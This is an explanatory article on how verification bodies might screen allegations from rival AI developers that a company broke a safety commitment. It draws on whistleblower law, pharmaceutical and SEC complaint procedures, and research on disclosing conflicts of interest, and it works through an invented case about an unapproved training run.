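# Screening competitor-sourced allegations in AI safety verification

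## Who reports a rival AI developer, and why the reports need screening

In AI safety verification, a competitor-sourced allegation is a claim that a company has broken a safety commitment, such as a promise to let outsiders test a new model before release. The claim comes from a rival company, someone tied to it, or someone it has encouraged or paid. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems now make such promises alongside one another, and each would gain if a regulator, the public or the other signatories came to believe that a competitor had cheated. Some of these accusations will be true. A rival hires the accused company's engineers, buys from the same suppliers and probably watches the same market more closely than any official does, so it may well notice a breach early.

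A mutual safety commitment is a promise that each developer makes on the understanding that the others will keep it too. For example, developers might promise to hold back a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) until an outsider has assessed the risks. Keeping that promise takes time, so a competitor that secretly breaks it gains a lead. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, describe the same temptation between states that sign an AI agreement, because a state can benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself, as long as nobody finds out. A verification regime, meaning the rules and bodies by which the parties check that the others keep the commitment, is intended to make violations likely to be discovered.

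Audits and technical monitoring can do part of this work, but they are less good at establishing what a particular run is for, or whether the evaluator saw the version that the company went on to use. Staff know these things. Beri and Baker observe that for many kinds of wrongdoing, insiders may be the only people in a position to know. To get this knowledge, a regime has to invite people to report, and it then can't easily choose who does.

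### Where the commitments stand in December 2026

The most prominent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*, each company committed to run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to oversee those controls, have an external party assess them independently, and name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the deadlines are 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies also aim to have their board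 committees meet by the January date.

Each company's auditor and board committee look only at that company, and under the Accord "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories agree to meet regularly on standards and best practice, but published accounts of the Accord mention no way for one of them to question another's compliance. There is also no obvious agency to complain to. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document is not legally binding, carries no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it. However, the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes an argument that, because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, could act against a company that breaks them. If that is right, a company could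 already report a rival to the Commission, but there would be no procedure for dealing with the accuser's interest in the accusation.

A second arrangement, a standards body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is still being planned. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026), and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave the hoped-for launch as the end of 2026 or early 2027. The three companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, lists among its planned tasks setting standards for testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying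 outside auditors, and adds that nobody has yet set out its enforcement powers. A Chinese-language account, 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the body would also spell out how the companies are to carry out their earlier voluntary safety commitments, a task that bears directly on verification. It reports a worry within the industry that the body could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open-source models. In this plan, incident reporting means a developer reporting on itself. If the body also handled reports about other developers, it would have to explain why a fourth company should trust an organization founded by three competitors to handle them.

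The newest set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, came out on 4 December at a Buckingham Palace reception attended by executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The industry-backed principles include "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they are not intended to shape a future regulatory system.

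By early December 2026, no agreement between AI developers that included a procedure for receiving allegations had become public. The Accord's regular meetings may or may not amount to such a procedure. Competition law may be one reason for the absence. The Center for AI Safety mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of unlawfully agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the companies would need a narrow government waiver even to discuss the pace of development. A channel for competitors to report what they know about each other's training runs would raise the same difficulty, perhaps more sharply.

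### What California requires

The law has gone further than the companies have, at least for people who report on their own employer. California's governor approved the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*).

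The Act protects a narrow group of "covered employees". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these are employees whose responsibilities include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce any rule, policy or contract that stops them from disclosing such risks. A data-centre technician who notices that an unusually large run has begun would seem to fall outside the definition, unless safety work is part of the job.

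Large frontier developers must also provide an internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the employee must believe in good faith either that the information indicates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the employer must update the reporting employee every month on the investigation and any action taken, and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of disclosures and responses. It must also notify staff of their rights in writing once a year and obtain their acknowledgement. An employee who wins a case under these provisions can recover attorney's fees.

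The Act barely covers accusations between companies. The accused developer runs the internal channel for its own staff, so a rival company can't use it, and the definition does not clearly include engineers who have left. The Act also doesn't cover promises between developers, so an employee's report of a broken promise would count only if the breach also created a catastrophic danger of the kind described or violated one of the Act's own duties.

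### What the research covers

Proposals for verifying AI agreements give a larger role to people who report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among the personnel-based ways of checking compliance, alongside technical ones such as security features built into AI chips. Building on that work, Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND describe a central, industry-wide office that would receive, process and investigate tips and offer incentives to the people who send them. They see uses for it in domestic AI rules, export controls on AI chips, and international agreements.

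Their evidence is 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation, and one on Wikipedia. They excluded anything before 1970. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, none of them AI. For each case they filled in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work, which typically took between an hour and a half and three hours. They left fields empty where the evidence was thin, so many of their results are ranges or lower bounds.

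At least 90% of the people in the sample worked for the organisation they reported, and about four in five of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% appeared to have some moral motive, at least a third also bore a grudge, and 27% were partly motivated by money. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Half first reported to somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to somebody outside it. At least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which is much more than a competitor usually knows.

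Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample of thirty is small and over-represents famous cases, which may partly explain their figure for insiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reports that 62% of its whistleblowers are insiders, so more than a third come from outside the companies they report. The most important limit here is that the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded. It can show what moves people to come forward, but not how often reports are false or what false reports look like.

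Beri and Baker deliberately leave aside how a whistleblower programme should process tips and consider only how to attract them. They discuss false reports briefly, in reply to the objection that rewards encourage them. They argue that the number of false reports matters little for compliance, and that the chance of a false report succeeding matters more. The SEC received roughly 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, so an office can evidently handle a large volume of unhelpful tips. Their argument is fair as far as it goes, but it depends entirely on the sorting, and they themselves report the criticism that the SEC's sorting staff, some 30 to 50 people, is far too small. A competitor with lawyers, technical staff and a reason to make one false report convincing is also a harder problem than volume alone.

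Harry Markopolos, one of the two people in the sample who were certainly outsiders, was working for a competing investment firm when he first reported his suspicions about Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme to the SEC. He is also the only person in the study for whom money may have been the sole motive. His suspicions were correct, but a rule against accepting reports from competitors, or from people who hoped to profit, would have excluded them.

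### The kinds of competitor-sourced allegation

A report can be linked to a rival in several ways, which differ in what the reporter is likely to know and how easy the link is to see.

- The rival company itself, writing through its executives or lawyers. Its interest is plain. Its knowledge is usually second-hand, from suppliers, customers, job candidates and industry talk.
- A current employee of the rival, writing on their own account. Nobody may have asked for the report, and the employee may believe every word, but their pay and shares depend on how the two companies fare.
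- A former employee of the accused developer who has since joined the rival. This person saw the accused from the inside, up to the day of leaving. Anything later comes from old colleagues.
- An insider at the accused developer whom the rival has encouraged or paid. This source has the best access of all, and from outside the report looks exactly like one from an ordinary whistleblower. The payment need not be money: a job offer would do.
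- A third party that the rival funds, such as a research group or a campaign. Its staff may have no idea that the funder cares about the outcome, or may know it very well.

These categories cover many people. The AI industry is close-knit, as Beri and Baker remark, and engineers move between the leading companies often enough that many honest reporters will have some tie to a competitor of the company they report. The term "competitor-sourced" therefore describes only where an allegation comes from.

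The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalty that a tip leads to. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, unless the penalties are large enough to be an incentive in themselves. They add that some people, such as auditors, already have strong reasons to find wrongdoing and perhaps should not qualify on the same terms. They do not mention competitors, but the same reasoning applies to a company that would gain a lead from a rival's suspension. It hardly needs a reward, and its employees may not need one either.

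Employees of AI companies already criticize rival companies in public. In July 2025 safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its Grok 4 model without publishing a report on its safety testing, as Maxwell Zeff reported for TechCrunch that month. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, which nobody outside xAI could check. In the list above, these critics are current employees of rivals speaking for themselves. Their allegation was easy to screen because their employers were publicly known and any reader could confirm in a few minutes, without trusting either of them, that xAI had published no report.

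### A running case

Harder cases look more like this invented one. Two developers, A and B, have agreed that neither will start a training run above a set size until an outside evaluator has cleared it. The agreement has a triage body, which receives reports and decides which go further. Over a few weeks, it receives three sets of papers.

Report 1 is a letter from B's lawyers. It claims that A has started a run above the limit without clearance.

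Report 2 carries the signature of an engineer who left A for B four months ago, and it makes the same claim.

Report 3 is really three reports. They are anonymous, they arrive within one week, and their wording is similar.

Several explanations fit the five documents the triage body has received. A may have broken the agreement. In that case, B heard of it through the engineer, and three of A's own staff, alarmed, wrote in separately using a shared draft. A may instead be running something large that the agreement allows, such as tests on an existing model, and B has honestly misread the signs. Or B may know that nothing has happened and have produced all the documents itself to tie A up for a month while it finishes its own model. The triage body cannot tell from the documents alone whether they rest on five people's separate knowledge or on a single conversation in B's offices.

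### The two errors

The triage body can act on a false report or ignore a true one. Either mistake harms A, B and the agreement.

If the verifier acts on a false report from B, A is harmed first. Inspectors go through its computing records and may see plans that would be useful to B. A may have to pause a run it was free to carry out, and customers and investors who hear of the inquiry may act before the result is known. B gains for a while, but A can then use the same channel against B, and now has a motive and an example to follow. If B was merely mistaken, it also loses credibility that it will need when it makes a correct report. The agreement is harmed more slowly. Drawing on earlier economic work on rewards for whistleblowers, Beri and Baker explain that once false reports succeed often enough, a firm expects punishment whether or not it complies, and so loses its reason to comply.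 If the agreement is voluntary, A can also leave.

If the triage body ignores a true report, B is harmed first, because it held back its own run while A went ahead, and it may never make up the lost months. The next time clearance is late, B's managers will remember this and may reasonably decide to start early too. Despite its apparent gain, A now has a large model that no outsider has assessed, and if something goes wrong with the model, it will probably happen at A first. The people at A who reported the run learn that reporting achieves nothing. Beri and Baker found that doubt about whether anyone would act on a tip was among the main deterrents to reporting, present in at least 40% of their cases, and they warn that failing to impose penalties after true tips discourages later ones. The agreement can continue for some time with both companies as members but neither restrained by it.

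The harm from ignoring a true report grows for as long as the training run continues. In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing with a known end lasted a median of three years, far longer than A would need to finish its model and put it to use. The harm from a false report depends on how the triage body responds. A letter asking A to account for its large computing jobs over the past month would take some staff time and cause a little irritation, even if every word from B is untrue. But A could lose its place in the market if the body ordered it to halt the run on the basis of the same papers.

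## The reporter's motive, belief and declared interests

Triage staff who open Report 2 in the running case, from the engineer who left A for B, will want to know whether to trust her. That question combines three others: why she is reporting, whether she believes what she wrote, and whether A actually started the run. People often confuse these, but answering one tells staff little about the other two.

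Suppose she wrote because she worries about safety at her old company. A former colleague told her that a very large job was running on A's main computing cluster. She knew of no visit by an evaluator, so she concluded that A had broken the agreement. Her motive is good and she believes the claim, but it is false, because the job is a long series of tests on an existing model, which the agreement allows.

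Now suppose that she dislikes her old manager and hopes the report will please her new one. The same colleague told her the same thing, and this time A did start the run. Her claim is true despite her poor motive. Or suppose that somebody at B drafted the letter and she signed it while privately thinking that the evaluator had cleared the run. She is being dishonest, but what she signed is still true if the evaluator never cleared it.

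What should happen to A depends on whether the claim is true, and what should happen to the reporter depends on whether she believed it. A regime should shield an honest reporter from reprisals and may want to penalise a dishonest one. Her motive affects neither decision, but it can help the triage body decide where to look. If she hopes to please B, for instance, it would be useful to know who at B saw the letter before she sent it.

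Computing records and the evaluator's diary can show whether A started a run, and the messages she received can show what she had reason to believe. Motive is much harder to establish, partly because people usually have more than one. Some of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, for instance, must have had both a moral motive and a grudge.

### From good faith to reasonable grounds

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 originally protected workers who reported wrongdoing only if they did so "in good faith". In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that this meant more than honesty. A worker who reasonably believed her allegations could still lose her protection if her main motive was personal hostility. Employers that had punished a whistleblower therefore had a good reason to argue about her character instead of her allegations.

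Parliament changed the rule in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. Good faith no longer affects whether the employer is liable, only compensation, which the tribunal may cut by up to 25% if the worker did not act in good faith. The same Act required the worker to reasonably believe that the disclosure was in the public interest, which is a test of the report's content rather than her motive.

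*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own law. Its Article 6, in the chapter *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection* (2020), sets two conditions for protection. The reporter must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting and fell within the Directive's scope, and must have reported it through a channel inside the organisation, to an outside authority or, in some circumstances, to the public.

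Recital 32 gives the reasoning. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before an EU law's articles, which courts use to interpret it.) The test depends on the circumstances and the information available to the reporter at the time. Reporters keep their protection if they make an honest mistake, but not if they knowingly report false information. The recital adds that their motives "should be irrelevant in deciding whether they should receive protection". On that wording, an insider at A who had been promised a job by B would still qualify, provided she had reasonable grounds for what she reported.

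Two limits matter for competitor-sourced allegations. Recital 43 extends protection to people who have no positive evidence but raise reasonable concerns or suspicions, and denies it to those who pass on "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay". The engineer left A before the alleged run began, so she knows about it only secondhand. She probably has reasonable grounds if her former colleague named the cluster, the start date and the rough size of the job, but probably not if she heard at a party that A was cutting corners. Some national laws are stricter than the Directive. A review of them published by EU Monitor found that several member states had left "reasonable suspicions" out of their definition of what people can report.

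The other limit is on who needs protection. Under recital 36, reporters need it because they depend economically on the organisation they report, so ordinary complainants and bystanders do not. Recital 39 extends protection to former workers, job candidates, suppliers and shareholders, all of whom the organisation could hurt. The engineer qualifies on this point because A could give her a bad reference or have her blacklisted, but B does not, since it doesn't depend on A for its living. Protection is therefore hardly an issue for Report 1, the letter from B's lawyers, and the remaining questions are whether the claim is true and, if it is false, whether B knew.

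The same test now applies to reports about AI companies. In November 2025 the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting channel for people who work with those companies. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and might show a violation, not definite proof. It gives August 2026 as the start of protection against retaliation for reports specifically about the EU's AI Act. Anyone who learned of a provider's practices through work can use the channel, so an engineer at B who heard about A's run from a shared supplier would seem to be eligible. AIWI, which supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns, discloses at the end of the article that it advised on drafting the channel's policies, so readers can take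 that into account when weighing its praise.

The European Court of Human Rights differs from the Directive on motive, although the Directive's drafters drew on its case law. Iacob Guja, who headed the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General, was dismissed after giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political pressure on prosecutors. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008) the Court held that the dismissal had violated his freedom of expression, and listed six factors for judging such cases. One factor is motive. The Court said that someone who acts from a personal grievance or in the hope of personal advantage does not deserve an especially strong level of protection.

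The Court kept that factor in *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), which concerned an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had passed clients' tax documents to a journalist. The Luxembourg courts had accepted that Raphaël Halet acted in good faith but fined him anyway, and the Court ruled in his favour. Good faith does not always protect the reporter, though. In *Gawlik v Liechtenstein* (2021), the Court upheld the dismissal of a doctor who had reported a colleague he suspected of killing patients, even though it accepted that he had no improper motive. He had not checked the paper files, which would have shown that the suspicion was baseless.

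The two bodies of law may differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Court weighs a particular punishment against a particular act of speech after the event, and can consider motive among other factors. A person deciding whether to report needs to know beforehand whether the law will protect her. She can judge her grounds for reporting, but she can't predict how a tribunal will view her feelings about her old manager.

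Some reporting schemes still require good faith. The whistleblower policy of UKAD (2020), the UK's anti-doping agency, invites reports from any person or organisation, and requires informants to act in good faith and with an honest belief based on reasonable grounds. Its list of definitions does not cover good faith, so an athlete who would gain a medal from a rival's disqualification can't tell from the policy whether hoping for the medal counts against her. An agreement between AI developers that copied the phrase would leave most of B's staff with the same doubt, and would give A an argument against nearly every report from someone who had changed employers.

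### Does a rival's report prove less?

Rules that protect reporters regardless of motive do not oblige anyone to believe a rival. The argument for giving B's report less weight is that B gains if the triage body believes A has cheated, and parties who gain from an accusation are more likely to make it when nothing is wrong. An accusation from B is therefore weaker evidence of A's guilt than the same accusation from someone with nothing at stake.

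B's gain from a lie, like the harm to A, depends on how the triage body responds. A lie that leads only to a letter of enquiry is worth almost nothing to B. The gain also differs from person to person within B. Its chief executive might care far more about it than an engineer with a small grant of options.

The claim that interested parties accuse more often when nothing is wrong is plausible, but it leaves out the risk of lying. A company caught making a false accusation will find it harder to get a hearing for a true one. This risk deters lying only if somebody establishes that the accusation was a lie, and many reports will end up unsubstantiated, meaning that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted them. The deterrent also weakens when the stakes are high enough. If a month's delay at A would put B permanently ahead, B may not care much about its credibility next year.

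The last step has a gap in it. Interest in the outcome can make B more likely to accuse A falsely, but it also makes B more likely to notice a real breach and report it. B employs people who can tell from a purchase of networking equipment or a burst of hiring what kind of run a competitor is preparing, and it has every reason to look. An outsider with no stake might see the same signs and say nothing, and so might an insider who fears for her job. The report loses weight only if interest increases false accusations by a larger factor than it increases true ones, and the general argument does not establish that. (How to put figures on this belongs with the question of corroboration.)

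A reporter's interest mainly affects how far its unsupported assertions can be trusted. If B's lawyers write that A has started a run, the triage body has only B's word. If they attach a supplier's delivery note with a serial number, the body can ask the supplier about it. B may have chosen its documents selectively or even forged them, and staff should check for both. But a genuine delivery note is still evidence when it comes from a rival.

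The evidence on how often interested accusers are right is thin. One useful source is the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, which runs the complaints procedure for the British pharmaceutical industry's code on promoting medicines. It receives complaints about drug companies from rival companies, doctors, employees and members of the public. Its annual report for 2025 records 192 complaints that year. Ten came from rival companies, and nine of those went forward. Another four were cases in which companies reported themselves. Of the remaining 178, 87 went forward, or 49%. Only two of the 13 complaints from people who described themselves as current or former employees or contractors went forward.

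Ten is a small sample, and "going forward" means that staff saw a possible breach, not that a panel found one. Panels found a breach in 58% of the cases received in 2024, but that figure mixes rivals' complaints with everyone else's. Rival companies also face two hurdles that other complainants don't. Their chief executive must authorise the complaint, and they pay an administrative charge if it fails. In 2025 the charge was £5,000 for each matter ruled on if the complainant was a member of the industry association and accepted the panel's decision. These hurdles probably explain much of the high pass rate. Still, the rate suggests that a system can get well-prepared complaints from parties with an obvious interest, provided that weak complaints cost them something.

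An accuser who stands to gain from an allegation can be right or wrong, as activist short sellers illustrate. They bet that a company's share price will fall and then publish allegations against it, so they profit when investors believe them. In 2020 Hindenburg Research, which announced that it held such a bet, accused the electric truck maker Nikola of deceiving investors. A jury convicted Nikola's founder of fraud two years later, although President Trump pardoned him in 2025. In 2016 a Hong Kong tribunal found that the short seller Andrew Left had published false or misleading claims about the property company Evergrande. Evergrande's default on its debts in 2021 did not make his 2012 report accurate. Such cases can't show how often interested accusers are right, because people remember the spectacular ones.

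Motive and interest should therefore matter at different points in a regime's rules. A reporter who had reasonable grounds for her report should not be refused protection because her motive was bad. If she has an interest in the outcome, the triage body should seek more evidence before taking any step that would reward that interest, so it has to know what the interest is.

### What a declaration of interest should cover

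A declaration of interest states what the reporter, or whoever stands behind the report, could gain if the report is believed. For reports about AI developers, it would need to cover at least the following.

- Employment. The reporter's present employer, any job at the accused developer or one of its competitors in recent years, and the date of each move.
- Job offers. An offer from a competitor matters as much as a job there, and more if the offer came shortly before the report. Talks that have not yet led to an offer count too.
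- Shares, options and other holdings. The form should ask for approximate value and for recent purchases and sales, in the accused developer as well as its competitors.
- Money for the report itself. This includes legal fees paid by someone else, a promise to cover any damages, and any reward that depends on the outcome.
- Contact with a competitor about the report. Did anyone at another developer suggest it, help write it, supply information for it or see it before the triage body did?
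- Principal funders, if the reporter is an organisation.

A reporter's interests can change during a case. She may have no job offer when she writes her report but have one three weeks later, so her duty to declare interests should last as long as the case does.

The triage body needs to see the full declaration. The accused developer does not, but it has a fair claim to know what kind of interest lies behind the accusation, since that may help it explain why the accuser misread the evidence. Even a summary can expose a confidential or anonymous reporter. "A former employee who now works for a competitor" might fit four people in a small industry, and with the date of departure it might fit only one. It would be sensible to give the developer a broad category and to agree the wording with the reporter beforehand.

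The triage body can easily confirm a reporter's employer, and a statement can support a declared shareholding, but a conversation in a corridor at B leaves no record. The body can therefore ask B, as a party to the agreement, to state whether anyone acting for it encouraged, paid for or helped with any report about A in the past six months. If the body periodically asks every signatory the same question, B can answer without learning that a report exists. A false answer would be B's own breach of the agreement, and its managers could not later call it one employee's private decision.

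Concealing an interest is different from making a false claim. The engineer may have hidden her options in B because she feared that nobody would read the rest of her report, and A may still have started the run. The body should therefore keep examining the claim, but revise any steps it took because it trusted her, such as counting her as a disinterested witness. If she concealed the options deliberately, she might forfeit any reward. Under the Directive's test, the concealment alone would not remove her protection against retaliation, because that depends on her grounds for believing the report. Penalties for falsehood in the report itself are a separate matter.

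### Existing forms

The PMCPA comes close to this model. Under its *Actions on Complaints*, a complainant that is not a pharmaceutical company has to say whether it has a commercial, financial or other interest in the matter, in the company concerned or in a competitor. Being a current or former employee counts as an interest. The PMCPA passes these interests to the accused company and normally includes them in its published report, but does not share the complainant's name or contact details. In August 2026 the PMCPA opened a consultation on changing its procedure, with a new version planned for early 2027, and proposed no change to these rules (PMCPA, 2026).

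A pharmaceutical company may not complain to the PMCPA about another company until it has offered talks between senior people and that company has refused or the talks have failed. The PMCPA's *Make a complaint* page warns company staff not to get round this rule by complaining in a personal capacity. Without the warning, a company could avoid the talks, and the risk of being charged for a failed complaint, by asking an employee to complain.

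Talks between companies suit a dispute over an advertisement that has already appeared, but under an AI agreement, advance notice could give A time to move or rename a training run. If the triage body required B's staff to report through B, it would also miss reports that B's managers would rather not make, perhaps because B is doing the same thing. A better rule would let B's staff report personally but require them to declare whether B knew about the report. The triage body could then treat any report B knew about as B's own.

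The PMCPA's figures also show how much such a system relies on complainants' descriptions of themselves. In 2025, 61 of the complaints that went forward came from people who called themselves health professionals, and the PMCPA could confirm this for only 15 of them, for example from a National Health Service email address. The number going forward from current or former employees and contractors fell from 23 among complaints received in 2023 to six in 2024 and two in 2025. One possible explanation among several is that some insiders now describe themselves as something else, knowing that the company will learn of any interest they declare.

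The SEC's *Form TCR*, on which people submit tips, has a question about whether the complaint concerns an organisation where the complainant is or was an officer, director, lawyer, employee, consultant or contractor. If so, she must state whether she has already reported the matter inside that organisation. The SEC also asks how and from whom she obtained the information. The remaining eligibility questions cover such things as work for regulators and foreign governments, family ties to the agency's staff, and criminal investigations. The form has a box for the complainant's occupation, but no question about who employs her now or about shares or bets against the accused company.

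Harry Markopolos, who reported Madoff while working for a competing firm, would answer "no" to the relationship question on the current form. His employer's interest would emerge only if he mentioned it when explaining how he came by his suspicions. This design is reasonable for an agency that wants tips from everyone, investigates them itself, and uses the form to find out what the reporter could have seen. But in a mutual agreement among a few developers, where each has an interest in the others' misfortune, the most useful question would be whether the reporter's employer has an interest in the allegation, which the form does not ask.

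The SEC's form deals better with the consequences of a false answer. Complainants in the whistleblower programme sign under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge, and anyone who knowingly makes a false statement risks prosecution and loses the chance of an award. SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* adds that people who file online must complete the declaration to be eligible for an award or additional confidentiality protections. A triage body could also tie declarations to benefits that reporters want, for instance by offering its strongest confidentiality only to those who have declared their interests.

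The European Commission accepts a formal complaint about State aid, meaning public support that could distort competition, only if the complainant shows that the aid affects its interests. The Commission had received many complaints that were poorly supported or had little to do with competition, and a 2013 reform made a set form compulsory. Complainants must say on the form whether they are a competitor, a trade association or another kind of party, and explain how the aid affects them. If they cannot show that it affects their interests, the Commission keeps the submission as general market information.

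On this form, a commercial interest entitles the complainant to be heard, and the complainant states that interest clearly to the authority at the outset. This makes sense when the harm at issue is to competitors. A broken safety commitment does harm competitors, so B's lawyers could reasonably complete such a form. But it also harms people outside the industry, and the State aid rule would be too narrow to cover them.

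### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure can also make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Each received written advice from another participant who could examine the jar closely. The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, but paid others more when the estimate was high, which gave those advisers a reason to exaggerate. Only some estimators learned of this arrangement.

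The advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed recommended higher values than those whose conflict stayed hidden. The estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate and they earned less than estimators who did not know. The three researchers suggested that an adviser may exaggerate more to offset the discount she expects, and may feel freer to do so once the other person has been warned.

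They obtained a similar result in 2011 with house prices instead of coins. In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow her advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

Other experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias if the person receiving the advice could punish the adviser. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid one when they knew they would have to disclose it.

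It is unclear how much of this applies to a triage body. The participants were students, patients or members of the public, whereas triage staff would be professionals who see many reports. The people estimating the coins in a jar had one source they could not check, but triage staff can ask A for records and ask the reporter how she knows. Triage staff also have no social reason to spare B's feelings, so the pressure to comply should matter less to them, except perhaps when the reporter is a well-known engineer they have met at conferences.

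The exaggeration seems more likely to carry over. Once B's lawyers have stated on the first page that their client competes with A, they may feel entitled to write "there is no doubt" on the second. The insufficient discounting could also carry over, since even professionals have no obvious way to work out how much to discount a claim for a declared interest. This counts against using declarations mainly as an instruction to be sceptical.

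A declared interest should lead to a particular check. If the engineer holds shares in B, the body would look at recent trades, and if B helped with drafting, it would ask which facts the engineer knew before B became involved. The form can also leave less room for exaggeration by asking for verifiable details, such as dates, locations, equipment and names, instead of asking how serious the breach is. A technical reviewer could assess the claim before seeing the declaration, although the letterhead on a letter from B's lawyers would reveal B's involvement.

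### Two difficult declarations

Suppose the engineer in Report 2 still holds $2 million of shares in A from her years there and now also has options in B worth $300,000. If a form asked only whether she had a financial interest in a competitor, she would answer "yes" and wrongly appear to gain from a finding against A. If such a finding cut the value of her A shares by 10% and raised that of her B options by 20%, she would lose $200,000 and gain $60,000, a net loss of $140,000. That loss is a reason to think she believes her claim, though it does not make the claim true.

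The figures could easily support the opposite conclusion. If she sold her A shares a week before writing, the sale is the most important entry on the form. Or her A shares may be worth little to her because A is private and restricts sales, while B's options become valuable only if B raises money soon, which a scandal at A could help it do. The declaration must therefore cover amounts, restrictions and recent transactions. It should also cover money she might lose, which ordinary forms tend to leave out. If A can cancel a former employee's shares for breach of confidence, she has taken a considerable risk by writing, and the triage body has a further reason to keep her name confidential.

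The other test case is a report about A's run from a non-profit research group. A foundation that belongs to B's founder pays 40% of the group's budget. The researcher who wrote the report has no shares in B, no job offer from it and no contact with it, and she may not even know where the money comes from. She could honestly answer "no" to every question about her own interests, and the triage body would record the report as coming from a disinterested source.

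The connection would come out only if someone asked the organisation about its funding. The organisation should be asked to name every funder that provided more than some share of its budget, say 10%, over the past three years, and the people behind any intermediary, since a donor can give through another charity. It should also be asked whether any of those funders suggested the subject or saw the report in draft. If the founder did neither, the interest is weak. The group may still prefer not to annoy its main donor, which could affect which companies it investigates even if it never affects a finding.

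The source of the allegation then matters more than the funding. If the group worked from satellite images of a data centre and public planning records, the triage body can examine the same material and largely disregard the founder. If the group relied on an unnamed person who "has knowledge of A's operations", the body needs to ask whether that person works at B, because Report 1 and the non-profit's report might then rest on the same information.

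## Supplying information and making a formal accusation

In the running case, B's lawyers may have sent their letter, Report 1, to tell the triage body what B has heard and let it decide what to do. B is then an informant. Or B may want to use a right under the agreement to demand that inspectors visit A, which would make it a formal complainant.

An informant supplies information but has no power to trigger a formal step. The office that receives a tip may ask questions, investigate or file it without further action. A formal complainant is a named party with a right to a decision or an inspection, so an office that ignored its accusation would break its own rules.

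| | Informant | Formal complainant |
|---|---|---|
| Sets in motion | Whatever the office chooses to do | A decision or an inspection, usually by a deadline |
| Must reveal | What they know and how they know it; sometimes not their name | Name, grounds and evidence, much of which the accused will see |
| Risks | Reprisals, if the accused works out who they are | Costs, loss of the right to accuse again, and a public failure |

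A regime might reasonably let a rival company supply information but not make a formal accusation. A formal accuser can start an inspection and so burden a competitor, whereas the office can decline to act on a tip. Formal accusers also often see part of the accused's defence, and a rival might learn something useful from it.

The argument for letting B make a formal accusation is that the office may wrongly set B's letter aside because it is short of staff or reluctant to upset A. If that happens, an informant has no remedy, even though B may be the party that loses most from the breach. A right to accuse protects B against this, but it matters less the more B trusts the office.

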